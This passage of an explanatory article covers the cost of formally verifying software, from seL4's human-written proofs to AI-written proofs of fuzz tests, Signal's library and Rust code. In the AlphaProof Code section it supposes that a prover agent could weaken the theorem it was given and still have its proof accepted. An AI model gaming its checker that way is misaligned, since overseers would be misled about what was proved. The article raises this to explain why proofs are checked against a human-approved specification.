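| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |
| Proof of the fast path (added later) | 0.4 |
| Integrity proof (added later) | 0.6 |
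| Confidentiality proof (added later) | 3.4 |
| Check of the compiled binary (added later) | 2 |
| Formal link between capDL and the kernel (added later) | 2 |

The figures for the original proof are rough estimates. Those for the fast path and the security proofs come from weekly records.

Building the kernel itself took little effort. The programmers wrote the first C version in three weeks because the Haskell prototype had already settled the design. A team in Karlsruhe that had already built one L4 kernel needed about six person-years for its next, Pistachio, so designing seL4 for proof doesn't seem to have added to the work of building it.

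The original proof took about nine times as much work as the kernel. Nearly half of that work produced things other projects could reuse, such as the formal treatment of C and libraries of facts about fixed-size machine words. Klein and colleagues estimated that they could verify a similar new kernel in 6 person-years, or 8 including building the kernel. That estimate applies to the few people who already know the method.

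The later security proofs reused the earlier work. Integrity took about seven months because the team could prove it on the abstract specification and use refinement to extend the result to the C code. They thought a direct proof on the C code would have taken roughly ten times as long. Confidentiality took 41 months of work, almost half of it spent removing nondeterministic choices from the abstract specification and repairing the older proofs to match.

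### What a verified line costs

Klein and colleagues put the cost of the kernel and its original proof at $362 per line of code, and the cost of repeating the work at $127 per line. They compared this with the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security, which has seven levels of assurance. An industry rule of thumb for the sixth level is $1,000 per line, or about $8.7 million for a kernel the size of seL4. The 2009 paper gave this figure as $10,000 per line, which they later called "an embarrassing typo". Even the seventh level does not require a formal proof that the code matches its design. The comparison is loose, though, because it sets one project's costs against a rule of thumb, and the cost of certification also includes an outside evaluation.

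seL4 compares less favourably with ordinary software. SLOCCount, a program that estimates development effort from the number of lines, gives 4 person-years for a kernel of this size with no special assurance. The project took five to six times that estimate, and a repeat would take twice the estimate. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) uses the factor of five. Both ratios depend on how accurately the formula estimates the effort of ordinary development.

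At $127 per line, writing and verifying the 20 million lines of Linux would cost about $2.5 billion. This estimate assumes that the cost of proof rises in proportion to the amount of code, but the records from seL4 suggest that it rises faster.

### Why proofs grow faster than programs

People often measure proofs in lines because lines are easy to count. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, a ratio of 23 to 1. That total includes general libraries and some tool-generated proofs. The two refinement proofs alone come to 165,000 lines, a ratio of about 19 to 1.

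Lines of proof are a reasonable guide to effort, at least within one team. *Productivity for Proof Engineering* (Staples et al., 2014) compared person-weeks with lines of proof across nine projects related to seL4 and found a strong linear relationship, with twice as much proof taking about twice as much work.

The relationship between a proof and the statement it proves is different. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, examined 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate theorems from which people build a large proof. They measured the size S of each statement by counting the distinct definitions needed to write it, including the definitions that those rely on. They measured the proof by its length P in lines, including every lemma it uses from the same project. For the invariants of seL4's abstract specification,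 the best-fitting curve was approximately:

`P = 0.043 S² − 4.4 S + 100`

On this curve, a statement that needs 400 definitions has a proof of about 5,000 lines, and one that needs 800 has a proof of about 24,000. The curve accounts for 94% of the variation in proof length. The main theorem of that part of the project needs 949 definitions, and its proof took 32,214 lines, compared with about 35,000 on the curve.

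Proof work can grow faster than the kernel because verifiers have to show that each operation preserves each invariant. A kernel with 10 operations and 10 invariants has 100 such facts to prove, and a kernel twice the size, with 20 of each, has 400. Most of these facts are easy because most operations have nothing to do with most invariants, but a person or a tool still has to prove them. A team at UCLA met the same problem in the 1970s. After 5 person-years on a secure version of Unix, it had finished 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs about the code, and it concluded that invariants dominated the work.

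Nobody can use the curve to estimate the cost of a new project. Matichuk and colleagues got their best fits by ignoring definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses, and nobody knows which those are until the proof exists. For seL4's confidentiality proof, the curve explained 73% of the variation with this correction and only 15% without it. The coefficient of S² ranged from 0.006 to 4.1 across the six projects they studied. A later study of a large public archive of Isabelle proofs found a good quadratic fit for only about 50 of roughly 200 entries, though Klein, Andronick and colleagues note that software verification was well represented among those that fit.

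If verification effort does grow with the square of the specification's size, each quarter of a system would take a sixteenth of the effort to verify. Verifying all four quarters separately would then take a quarter of the original effort, plus the work of proving that the parts fit together. seL4 is hard to divide this way because its designers moved everything they could out of the kernel, and nearly everything left is connected to everything else. Drivers and services outside the kernel are better candidates because each can have its own short specification.

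### A small change with a large proof

The number of lines a programmer changes is a poor guide to how much proof has to change. The seL4 team needed two or three days to verify local optimisations that took a day to write. Occasionally the proof made the change smaller, as when an invariant showed that one line could replace a 20-line patch. A new system call that combined a few existing ones took one day to build and less than a week to verify.

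Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took much more work. The developers needed several months for the code, and the verifiers needed one and a half to two person-years, about a third of the effort they had already put into the proof. The old invariants needed only small changes, but the new code required many new ones, and every kernel operation had to preserve them.

Adding reply capabilities changed less than 5% of the kernel's code but took a lot of work to verify. When the file converter from the earlier example asks the file server for a document, the server needs a way to answer. The kernel creates a token, called a reply capability, when the request arrives, gives it to the server, and destroys it after one use. This makes a common exchange more efficient.

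Creating and destroying capabilities is safe only if a long list of conditions holds. The kernel had previously done both in a few carefully controlled places, but now it did them while delivering ordinary messages. The verifiers had to prove the conditions for each new path through the code. Where a condition turned out to be false, they had to write special proofs or change the invariants, and prove each changed invariant again for the whole kernel. Verifying the change took about one person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

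### The cost of keeping a proof

The team has to maintain the proofs as long as the kernel changes. After each change, a computer rechecks all the proofs and identifies which have broken, as a test suite would, and people repair them. Gerwin Klein (2015) told the seL4 mailing list, "It is significant work, but it's not so bad", and thought the team could keep it up. He added that they tried to choose changes that suited the kernel's existing design. Other features stayed on an experimental branch without a proof, sometimes for a long time.

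The seL4 proofs grew to about 500,000 lines by 2015, over 600,000 by 2017, and well over a million now, while the kernel stayed at around 10,000 lines of C. Much of the growth comes from new theorems and new processors, but all of the proofs need maintenance. In return, the team no longer has to fix ordinary programming errors in the verified code.

Verifying seL4 on each new processor takes another long project. On 64-bit Arm, Proofcraft announced the proof of confidentiality 28 months after it announced the proof of functional correctness, even though it could draw on earlier security proofs for other processors. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped pay for the work.

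The mixed-criticality systems (MCS) version, which gives threads time budgets, took longer still to verify. In 2017, Klein, Andronick and colleagues described real-time scheduling as a recent addition to the kernel. Brecknell's 2020 talk on seL4's proof engineering, *Adapting to demand*, listed mixed-criticality systems among the open problems. Proofcraft's first functional correctness proof for the MCS version came in 2026.

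The group did not work continuously through those nine years, because it was small, had other projects and lost its main funder in 2021. But a carmaker that wanted time budgets during that period had to choose between the feature and the proof.

### How people lowered the cost before AI

One approach was to let a compiler write part of the proof. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe Cogent, a programming language for low-level code such as file systems. Its compiler produces C code and a proof that the code matches a simpler mathematical description of the program. People verifying the program can then work with the description, which has no pointers to keep track of.

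CertiKOS, from Yale, is built in layers so that verifiers have less to consider at once. Suppose two processor cores share a list, and a lock ensures that only one of them changes it at a time. To get the lock, each core takes a numbered ticket and waits until its number comes up. On the lowest layer, the verifiers prove that this works for every order in which the two cores might act. On the layers above, they treat taking the lock as a single step and can ignore the tickets. They can verify most of the kernel's code as if only one core were running.

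The CertiKOS team used this method to verify mC2, a kernel of 6,500 lines of C and assembly that runs on several cores. seL4's proofs still don't cover multicore execution. The work on concurrency in mC2 took less than two person-years. mC2 has fewer features than a commercial kernel. It also assumes a simpler memory model than x86 processors have, although its developers expect the proof to carry over.

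The Hyperkernel project at the University of Washington redesigned the kernel's interface so that an SMT solver could do nearly all the proving. When a Unix program asks for a second reference to an open file, the kernel loops through a table to find the lowest free slot, and solvers have difficulty with loops of unknown length. In Hyperkernel, the program chooses the slot and the kernel only checks that it is free. The developers removed unbounded loops from all 50 of the system calls and other entry points this way, so the solver could examine each one completely.

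People still have to write the specification, which can be difficult. *Designing Systems for Push-Button Verification* (Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and Wang, 2017) points out that low-level correctness, such as the absence of overflows, is well understood, but that defining a correct system in general is harder. Some of the work also moves to programs, which now have to find their own free slots.

Other groups kept the ordinary loops and asked programmers to help the solver. In Dafny, a language from Microsoft Research, a programmer writes preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants next to the code, and a tool passes the resulting formulas to a solver. Verus does the same for Rust. Rust's compiler also ensures that while one part of a program can change a piece of data, no other part can read or change it. As a result, a verifier for most Rust code doesn't have to prove, as it would for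 C, that writing to one thread's record leaves another thread's record alone. Kernels often need linked lists and other structures that don't fit Rust's rules, and there the programmer has to supply more of the proof. Kernels verified with Verus include the microkernel Atmosphere.

These methods are faster but give somewhat less certainty. Isabelle's small proof checker examines every step of the seL4 refinement proofs. With Hyperkernel, Dafny or Verus, people have to trust the solver and the tool that translates the program into formulas, both of which are much larger than Isabelle's checker. When a solver fails, it may also be unclear whether the program is wrong or the solver needs another hint.

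### Why the ratios are hard to compare

The table shows four of these systems. The line counts for seL4, CertiKOS and Ironclad come from *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on Heiser's blog, microkerneldude. Ironclad is a Microsoft Research project written in Dafny.

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof-to-code ratio | Effort | What people proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
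| seL4 (2009) | 8,500 | 165,000 | 19 to 1 | 11 person-years, plus 9 for tools | The C code of a general-purpose kernel follows its full specification, on one core |
| CertiKOS (mC2) | 6,500 | 95,000 | 15 to 1 | Under 2 person-years for concurrency | A simpler kernel follows its specification, on several cores |
| Ironclad | 7,000 | 33,000 | 5 to 1 | 3 person-years | Libraries, drivers and small applications follow their specifications, on a kernel proved only to be memory-safe |
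| Hyperkernel | About 7,400 | Almost none by hand | Near zero | – | A kernel with a deliberately simplified interface follows its specification |

Heiser considers the proof-to-code ratio meaningless and illustrates this with a function that sorts a list of numbers. If the specification requires only that the result is in increasing order and has the right length, a function that ignores the numbers it is given and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on will pass. Requiring every number in the result to appear in the input rules that out, but a function that turns 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1 still passes. A full specification must also require each number to occur equally often in both lists. Each stronger specification needs a longer proof, although the code of a correct sorting function stays the same. A low ratio may therefore mean that the tools are good, or only that less was proved.

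Counting errors make comparisons between projects even less reliable. The comparison that prompted Heiser's post gave one system written in Rust a proof-to-code ratio of 7.5 to 1, but the updated counts gave 2.3 to 1. For seL4, Nelson and colleagues paired 480,000 lines of proof with 11 person-years of work. However, the 480,000 lines are the 2014 total for proofs and specifications, including the later security work, and by then the team had spent about 29 person-years on proofs and tools.

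Heiser prefers to compare the size of a proof with the square of the size of its specification. From his graph, he suggests that solvers may have cut the work by about a factor of five, though he warns that he has only six systems and that the lines on the graph are not predictions. The figures in his table give a factor nearer three. Dividing the thousands of lines of proof by the square of the thousands of lines of specification gives about 7 for seL4, and between 2 and 3 for Ironclad and the larger of the two Rust systems he lists. It gives 48 for CertiKOS, which mostly shows how poorly line counts compare across projects. Two-thirds of the specification lines he counts for CertiKOS describe the x86 hardware rather than the kernel.

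Solvers therefore seem to have reduced the work of proof several-fold for systems that suit them. In April 2025, Heiser gave them "a snowball's chance in hell" of soon coping with anything as interconnected as seL4. His prediction was about automatic solvers and came before AI agents had written millions of lines of checked proof.

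## How language models now write proofs about systems code

A language model's proofs often fail, but the proof assistant returns an error message that the model can use to try again. Nearly all AI-written proofs about software come from programs that repeat this process until the proof checker accepts the result. An SMT solver, by contrast, either settles a formula or gives up.

Take the theorem that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. A common definition of reversal moves the first element to the end of the reversed rest, so `rev (x :: xs) = rev xs ++ [x]`. Here `x :: xs` is the list xs with x added at the front, and `++` joins two lists. A model would probably try induction, which means proving the theorem for the empty list and then for any list that is one element longer than a list for which it holds. The proof assistant accepts the empty case, gets stuck on the longer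 list and prints what is left:

```
known:     rev (rev xs) = xs
to prove:  rev (rev xs ++ [x]) = x :: xs
```

The known fact doesn't apply yet because of the extra `[x]`. The model proposes a helper lemma, `rev (ys ++ [x]) = x :: rev ys` for every list `ys`, and proves it with a second induction. The lemma turns the left side into `x :: rev (rev xs)`, the known fact turns that into `x :: xs`, and the checker accepts the proof.

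Language models make things up, but a proof checker rejects an invalid proof and forces the model to try again, so an invented step wastes only time. This is central to the argument in Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) that AI will bring formal verification into the mainstream. Models still needed close supervision in 2025. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, completed many complex proof steps alone while a human expert acted as its "project manager".

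### Tests on seL4's own proofs

The seL4 proofs contain about 20,000 theorems and lemmas, so researchers can delete a human proof and ask a model for a new one. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, presented at the OSDI conference, illustrate the difficulty with a lemma called `cap_swap_valid_objs`. It concerns an operation that exchanges the capabilities in two slots. Simplified, it is a Hoare triple:

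```
{ no dangling pointers, and each capability may go in the other's slot }
  cap_swap
{ no dangling pointers }
```

The human proof has three lines:

```
apply (simp add: cap_swap_def)
apply (wp set_cap_valid_objs | simp split del: if_split)+
done
```

The first line replaces the name `cap_swap` with its definition, which writes each capability into the other's slot and updates the record of which capability came from which. In the second line, `wp` starts with the last operation and works backwards, computing what must hold before each one for the postcondition to hold at the end. Updating the record creates no pointers inside any object, so the condition stays the same. For the two writes, `wp` uses `set_cap_valid_objs`, an earlier lemma about writing one capability into one slot. `simp` simplifies what `wp` leaves, and the plus sign repeats both until nothing remains to prove.

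He and colleagues gave the lemma to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, then among the strongest models, with web search turned off so they could not look up the answer. Both recognised the seL4 context and chose some suitable commands, but neither found a valid proof. They misused `wp`, which seL4's developers wrote for the project, and cited lemmas that do not exist in seL4's library. Both still failed after several rounds of error messages.

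He and colleagues therefore trained much smaller models on seL4's existing proofs and surrounded them with Isabelle's own tools. They replayed each human proof and recorded what remained to be proved before every step, so a proof with five steps gave five training examples. Their models have 1.7 or 7 billion parameters and suggest only the next step. The search works like this:

1. Choose the most promising unfinished proof. At the start, the only one is the empty proof.
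2. Ask the model for several possible next steps and run each one in Isabelle.
3. Repair the steps that Isabelle rejects. If a step uses the right lemma with the wrong command, for example, try the lemma with other common commands. If it names a lemma that does not exist, try similar ones that do.
4. Discard duplicates and any proof whose remaining goal is false. Two Isabelle tools look for counterexamples, such as a = b for the goal "a < b or b < a".
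5. Score the proofs that are left, and go back to the first step.

The score is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each step so far. If the model gives step A a probability of 0.5 and step B 0.3, the search follows A first. If the best continuation of A has a probability of 0.4, that path scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is below B's 0.3, so the search goes back and tries B. If the search runs out of attempts, Sledgehammer tries to finish the proof. This Isabelle tool looks for relevant lemmas and passes them to automatic provers.

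This system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. FVEL, an earlier attempt on the same benchmark, trained models of similar size and proved 88 of 1,077 theorems, or 8%. When people worked with the new system, it cut the effort of writing proofs by 71.1% on average.

*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AutoReal. Its model also has 7 billion parameters, but it writes a whole proof in one go without consulting Isabelle, because repeated checking is slow in a project this large. To compensate, the researchers trained the model on about 200,000 proof steps, each with an explanation of what the step changes and why it helps. They also gave it the definitions and lemmas relevant to each theorem. Isabelle then checked each finished proof, and any containing "sorry" counted as a failure.

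AutoReal proved 341 of 660 theorems (51.67%) from all ten parts of the seL4 proofs. The best earlier result of this kind was 27.06% of 340 theorems, by GPT-4 in a test named Selene. The two tests used different theorems, and GPT-4 was already an old model, so the comparison shows little about which method is better. AutoReal also proved 53.88% of 451 theorems from three cryptography-related projects, which suggests that what it learned applies beyond seL4.

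### What the seL4 scores leave out

In all these tests, people had already done most of the difficult work. They had decided that the kernel should never contain dangling pointers, stated this as an invariant, and divided the proof that `cap_swap` preserves it into pieces as small as `set_cap_valid_objs`. The models tested on seL4 mostly had to find the right helper lemma in a library, whereas the model in the list example had to invent one. AutoReal had even less to find. In the example that Zhang and colleagues describe, its input contained a single helper lemma, which the proof needed.

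Most of the effort in seL4's first refinement proof went into invariants. A test that starts from finished statements cannot measure the work of finding the invariants a kernel needs or changing one that turns out to be false.

Easy lemmas are also common in the benchmarks. He and colleagues point out that nearly 40% of Selene's theorems have one-line proofs. A large project needs many such lemmas, so automating them saves time, but experts spend months on the harder ones. If a system proved 77.6% of all 20,000 theorems in seL4, people would still have to prove about 4,500, probably including most of the hard ones, and one unproved lemma can block the main theorem.

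The scores may also be too high because seL4's proofs have been public since 2014, and a general model's training data may include them. Zhang and colleagues kept the test theorems out of their own training examples, but they started from a model that others had trained on public code.

However, both systems use very small models, and the strongest models are now much better at proofs than GPT-5.1 was. Several groups have since tried these stronger models on programs with no existing proofs, where the model has nothing to copy and has to find the invariants itself.

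### From a fuzz test to a theorem

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest of these projects, a collaboration with the formal methods company Theorem. The team avoided writing specifications by hand because open-source programmers had already written fuzz tests, which are close to specifications.

A fuzz test is a small program that passes arbitrary bytes to a library and stops if anything goes wrong. A separate tool, the fuzzer, runs it millions of times with different bytes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for many open-source projects. Suppose a library reads a list of contacts from a file, where the first four bytes give the number of contacts and each contact takes 12 bytes. The fuzz test would call code like this:

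```
uint32_t count = read_u32(&in);
record *out = malloc(count * 12);
if (out == NULL) return 0;
for (uint32_t i = 0; i < count && has_record(&in); i++)
    read_record(&in, &out[i]);
```

A fuzzer can only report that no input it tried has crashed the program. Anthropic and Theorem turned the same test into a statement about all inputs:

```
for every input shorter than 64 MB,
every run of the compiled test program exits normally
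```

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the no-crash property requires a normal exit, meaning no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion. There are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs below 64 MB, so testing could never show that the property holds for all of them.

The code above has a bug because `count * 12` is a 32-bit number, which wraps around when the count is too large. If a file gives its count as 357,913,942 contacts, the program reserves only 8 bytes, and the first contact overflows them. If the file actually contains 80 contacts, only 880 of the 4.3 billion possible counts cause an overflow, or about one in 4.9 million. Modern fuzzers choose inputs more cleverly than at random, but no branch in the code separates the dangerous counts from the safe ones, so they have little to guide them.

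Attempting a proof leads directly to this bug. To prove that the write to `out[i]` is safe, a prover must show that `12 × i + 12` is at most the number of bytes reserved. Because i is less than the count, this would hold if the multiplication never wrapped around, but nothing in the program guarantees that. The proof cannot be completed without that guarantee, and a model that looks for a count large enough to break the inequality finds the bug. If the programmer adds a check that rejects counts above 357,913,941, the proof succeeds.

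Anthropic reports that Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, and others were logic errors. These results are easier to trust than the proofs because a maintainer can reproduce a bug by running the input that triggers it.

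In total, Claude proved the no-crash property for 239 fuzz tests across 123 libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the finished proofs run to about 180 million lines, roughly a hundred times the length of all the proofs ever written about seL4. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts Claude's total output for the project at a billion lines, a figure that probably includes abandoned attempts.

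Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, and they are long partly because they are about machine code. A test program of 18,000 instructions has a proof of about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. The prover has to track what every instruction does to the registers and memory, and work out things that are obvious in the source code, such as where an array ends. Working at this level also means the compiler doesn't have to be trusted, as with seL4 on the processors where the team checked the binary.

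### What the no-crash proofs cover

Each theorem is about one compiled file in one environment. The team built the libraries for RISC-V and statically linked each test program with musl, a small C library, so that all its code was in one file. They ran each program on a single thread in a mathematical model of Linux. Most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors, usually with glibc, a different C library that the system loads separately when the program starts.

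The bug fixes help x86 users too, because a mistake in the C source usually affects every processor. The proofs do not carry over, since an x86 compiler produces different instructions from the same source. If the source contains undefined behaviour that the RISC-V compiler happened to treat harmlessly, the x86 compiler may not. x86 users can reasonably think that the library is much less likely to have memory errors, but no theorem covers the compiled file they run.

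The theorems also cover only the calls that the fuzz test makes. If the contact library had a function for deleting a contact that the fuzz test never called, that function could corrupt memory every time it ran and the theorems would still hold. They also don't cover programs that call the tested functions in a different order or use a contact after freeing it.

Finally, a program can run to the end and still be wrong. A contact library that returned an empty list for every file would satisfy the no-crash property. Claude went beyond this property in two smaller experiments. It proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for that compression format, and it wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust and checked it with Verus.

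### Proving that Signal's code keeps secrets

Google DeepMind's agents worked on a single library, libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages between phones. The code had to do much more than avoid crashing, because a messaging program can deliver all messages correctly and still fail to keep them private.

A simplified version of the protocol shows how. Two phones share a secret key k₀. After each message, both compute a new key with a one-way function H, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse:

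`k₁ = H(k₀),  k₂ = H(k₁),  k₃ = H(k₂), …`

Each phone then deletes the old key. Someone who steals a phone and finds k₃ can't work back to k₂, so the earlier messages stay secret. This is called forward secrecy. The thief can still compute k₄ and all the later keys from k₃, so the phones regularly use public-key methods to agree on a fresh random secret s, and compute the next key from both k₃ and s. The thief doesn't know s, and so can't compute the new key or read the messages that follow. This recovery is called post-compromise security.

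If a programmer forgets the line that deletes the old key, messages still arrive, the program doesn't crash and the mathematical design of the protocol is still sound, but forward secrecy is lost. To rule this out, a proof has to connect the security of the protocol to the instructions that the phone executes. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proof as the first to do this for the unmodified code of a widely used protocol implementation.

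The AlphaProof Code system divides the work between several agents. One agent writes specifications in Lean with guidance from human experts, who decide what the theorems should be. The system also contains a formal description of Arm's 64-bit machine code. A team of prover agents then works without supervision, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's proof checker confirms that it proves the specification people approved.

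The comparison with the approved specification matters because a prover agent succeeds when the checker accepts its proof. If the agent could edit the theorem, it could replace "nobody can compute the old key" with a weaker statement, perhaps by accident, and the checker would accept a proof of that statement.

The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of Arm instructions. Nothing in the system proves those lines right, so people have to trust or review about one line for every 250 lines of proof. The work took four weeks, and people had to review about 1% of the code, according to a German news report, Jörg Schock's *AlphaProof Code: KI beweist Signal-Verschlüsselung* (2026). Reading 26,000 lines of Lean is still a substantial job, since few people have closely studied even seL4's abstract specification, which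 has 4,900 lines of Isabelle.

The proofs cover two parts of the protocol, the PQXDH handshake and the Triple Ratchet. In the handshake, two phones agree on their first key using methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The Triple Ratchet is the full version of the chain of keys described above. The agents proved that the handshake key stays secret and that the protocol provides authentication, forward secrecy and post-compromise security.

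They used two kinds of argument. Symbolic proofs assume that encryption is perfect, so only the right key can decrypt a message, and consider everything an attacker could do by intercepting, combining and replaying messages. Computational proofs treat the attacker as any efficient program and bound its chance of success, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Symbolic proofs are simpler but can miss attacks that exploit the mathematics of the encryption.

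Chaudhuri and colleagues also tested whether the system could recognise insecure code. According to Schock, they made a separate copy of the library and put back two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. This is stronger evidence than a failed proof of security, because a prover can also fail to prove that secure code is secure. But two bugs are a small sample, and public information about the old fixes could have helped the agents find them.

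EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that DeepMind verified a small program built around libsignal that sets up one-to-one conversations and sends messages in them. The theorem does not cover all of libsignal, much less the Signal app. No proof about libsignal will stop an attacker who takes over the phone's operating system from reading messages on the screen.

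### Ordinary Linux programs on x86

The security company Zellic set out to close one of the gaps in Anthropic's study by proving properties of x86 programs that use glibc. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports that the project began in mid-September, with experts guiding leading AI models. By the end of October, they had a Lean proof covering everything a small Linux program does from when the kernel loads it until it exits.

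This is much harder than it would be on RISC-V with musl, even for a trivial program. Before glibc runs a program's `main` function, it examines the processor, chooses the fastest version of many routines, and sets up memory. It executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl does on RISC-V. For example, musl's routine for comparing two pieces of text has 14 instructions and 4 jumps on RISC-V. The version glibc chooses on Zellic's processor compares many characters at once and has 316 instructions, with 45 jumps and 12 places where it can return. The provers also had to show that this version is correct, because every program runs it.

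The theorem specifies how every run that reaches `main` ends. It also allows a run to crash during glibc's start-up, but limits what the program may print if it does. It assumes that the processor is the same model as the one in Zellic's test machine, that requests to Linux for memory never fail, that nothing outside interferes with the program, and that the program has one thread and no separately loaded libraries. Some of these assumptions routinely fail on a busy server. Zellic calls its release a research preview, and the result is valuable mainly because it shows that proofs about programs running in the ordinary Linux environment are feasible.

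### From Rust to Lean

Working with machine code removes the compiler from the trusted computing base but makes every proof longer. Other groups start from the source code, and the Rust language makes this much easier than C does. Take a function that adds a fee to an account balance:

`fn add_fee(balance: &mut u32, fee: u32) { *balance += fee; }`

Rust's compiler already guarantees that the reference to the balance is valid and that writing through it changes nothing else. A tool called Aeneas uses these guarantees to translate the function into a Lean definition that has no memory or pointers at all:

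`def add_fee (balance fee : U32) : Result U32 := balance + fee`

The new balance is the function's result, and `Result` means that the calculation may fail, which happens if the sum doesn't fit into 32 bits. The theorem to prove is that the function returns the sum whenever it is below 2^32. A language model can handle such statements much more easily than facts about registers, and it can use Lean's mathematical library, which contains over 270,000 theorems (Lean, 2026).

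Microsoft announced in 2025 that it was rewriting parts of SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows, in Rust and verifying them this way. Cryptographic code suits the method because published standards define exactly what each routine should compute. Google's Anneal also uses Lean to prove properties of Rust code, including code marked `unsafe`, where the programmer is responsible for some guarantees the compiler normally provides.

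These proofs still depend on the Rust compiler and on Aeneas, so a user has to trust more than with a proof about the binary. Some people also trust a model's description of the code. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had a model describe an Anthropic software kit in Lean and prove things about the description. The attempt led to 16 sets of bug fixes, including some for race conditions, where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. But when a model writes the Lean description itself, nobody has proved that the description matches the code. seL4's developers faced the same gap between their Haskell prototype and their C code, and closing it took them three person-years.

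### How these results compare with seL4's

Keles complains that people mean many different things when they call software "formally verified", and these projects bear the complaint out.

| Project | What the theorem is about | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The kernel's C code, and its binary on some processors | Every system call does only what the full specification allows | Several cores, timing, hardware and boot code |
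| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 test programs compiled for RISC-V | The program exits normally on every input below 64 MB | Whether the output is right, and other builds of the library |
| AlphaProof Code | A test program for 64-bit Arm built on Signal's library | Secrecy and authentication of one-to-one conversations | The rest of the library and the phone |
| Zellic | A small x86 program with glibc | Every run that reaches `main` ends as specified | Other processor models, several threads and crashes at start-up |
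| SymCrypt | Cryptographic routines in Rust | The routine computes what the standard defines | The compiler and the translation to Lean |

A no-crash property is much weaker than seL4's functional correctness, which rules out crashes and also guarantees that results match the specification. The weaker property is still useful for a library that reads untrusted files, because malicious files usually take over a program through memory errors. It also did not require a long specification.

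AlphaProof Code's result is closer to seL4's security theorems than the no-crash proofs are. Like the confidentiality theorem, it is about what an attacker can learn, and it covers any attacker behavior the formal model allows. Experts also had to define precisely what security means for this software, which the no-crash proofs don't require.

A kernel like seL4 is also harder to verify than these programs because every operation has to preserve every invariant. Each of Anthropic's test programs starts from a known state, reads one input and stops. The prover needs invariants for the loops and data structures inside that run, but doesn't have to show that every other operation in the library preserves them. The 239 theorems are also largely independent, so changing one program doesn't break the proof about another. If the need to preserve every invariant is why proofs about kernels grow so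 much faster than kernels do, then 180 million lines of proof about separate programs are weaker evidence about a kernel of the same total size than they appear to be.

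## How fast the price of a proof is falling, and what a whole software stack would cost

Lines of proof were a fair measure of effort while people wrote them. Now that a model writes hundreds of thousands of lines for one small test program, tokens are a better measure. A token is a fragment of a word, and AI companies charge for each token a model reads or writes. The price per token can be used to calculate the cost of a proof in dollars and compare it with seL4's cost of $362 per line of code.

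### What the no-crash proofs cost

Most of the price data so far comes from Anthropic's study with Theorem, in which Claude proved that 239 fuzz tests always exit normally. Anthropic sells the tokens and Theorem sells verification, so neither is a neutral witness to where the price is heading. Press accounts of the study give these figures:

| Reported figure | Kind of figure | What it measures |
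|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions of tokens per proof | Measurement | All the model's reading and writing for one fuzz test |
| About 40% fewer tokens with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5 | Measurement | Half of a set of 36 small tasks |
| 17% fewer tokens | Measurement | Agents that share work, against agents that don't |
| Verification speed doubling about every two months | Trend | Seven models |
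| $220,000 to verify OpenSSL, or $14 per dependent package | Estimate | One widely used library |
| $134 million | Forecast | 95% of the machine code in the Nix package collection, by the end of 2027 |

If a typical proof takes 300 million tokens and has 600,000 lines, the model uses 500 tokens for each line of finished proof, perhaps 20 of them in the line itself. The rest go on reading the program, failed attempts and the checker's error messages. The cost depends on the mix of tokens, because companies charge much less for text the model has recently read than for text it writes. At an average of $1 per million tokens the proof costs $300, and at $10 it costs $3,000. All 239 proofs would then cost between $72,000 and $717,000. Even the higher sum is under a quarter of what seL4 and its first proof cost, though the 239 proofs establish a much weaker property.

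The 40% saving is hard to generalise from, since the tasks were small and the figure describes only half of them. The saving from shared work makes sense because each test program includes parts of the same C library, so a lemma about copying memory can be reused once it is proved. If the two savings multiply, they halve the number of tokens. But sharing work is a one-time improvement, whereas a better model may come out every few months.

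### Who would pay for OpenSSL

OpenSSL encrypts a large part of the world's web traffic and has roughly half a million lines of C. At $220,000, verifying it would cost less than 50 cents per line. Klein and colleagues estimated that repeating seL4 would cost $127 per line. The OpenSSL proof would still be cheaper per line if either number were far off, though it would again prove much less than seL4's.

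The figure of $14 per dependent package implies that about 15,700 packages rely on OpenSSL. Divided among that many packages, the cost of the proof looks almost negligible, but nobody may pay it, because everyone who uses any of those packages gains whether or not they pay. In 2014, researchers found the Heartbleed bug, which let attackers read the memory of servers running OpenSSL. Before then, the project received about $2,000 a year in donations, according to Steve Marquess, who managed its money.

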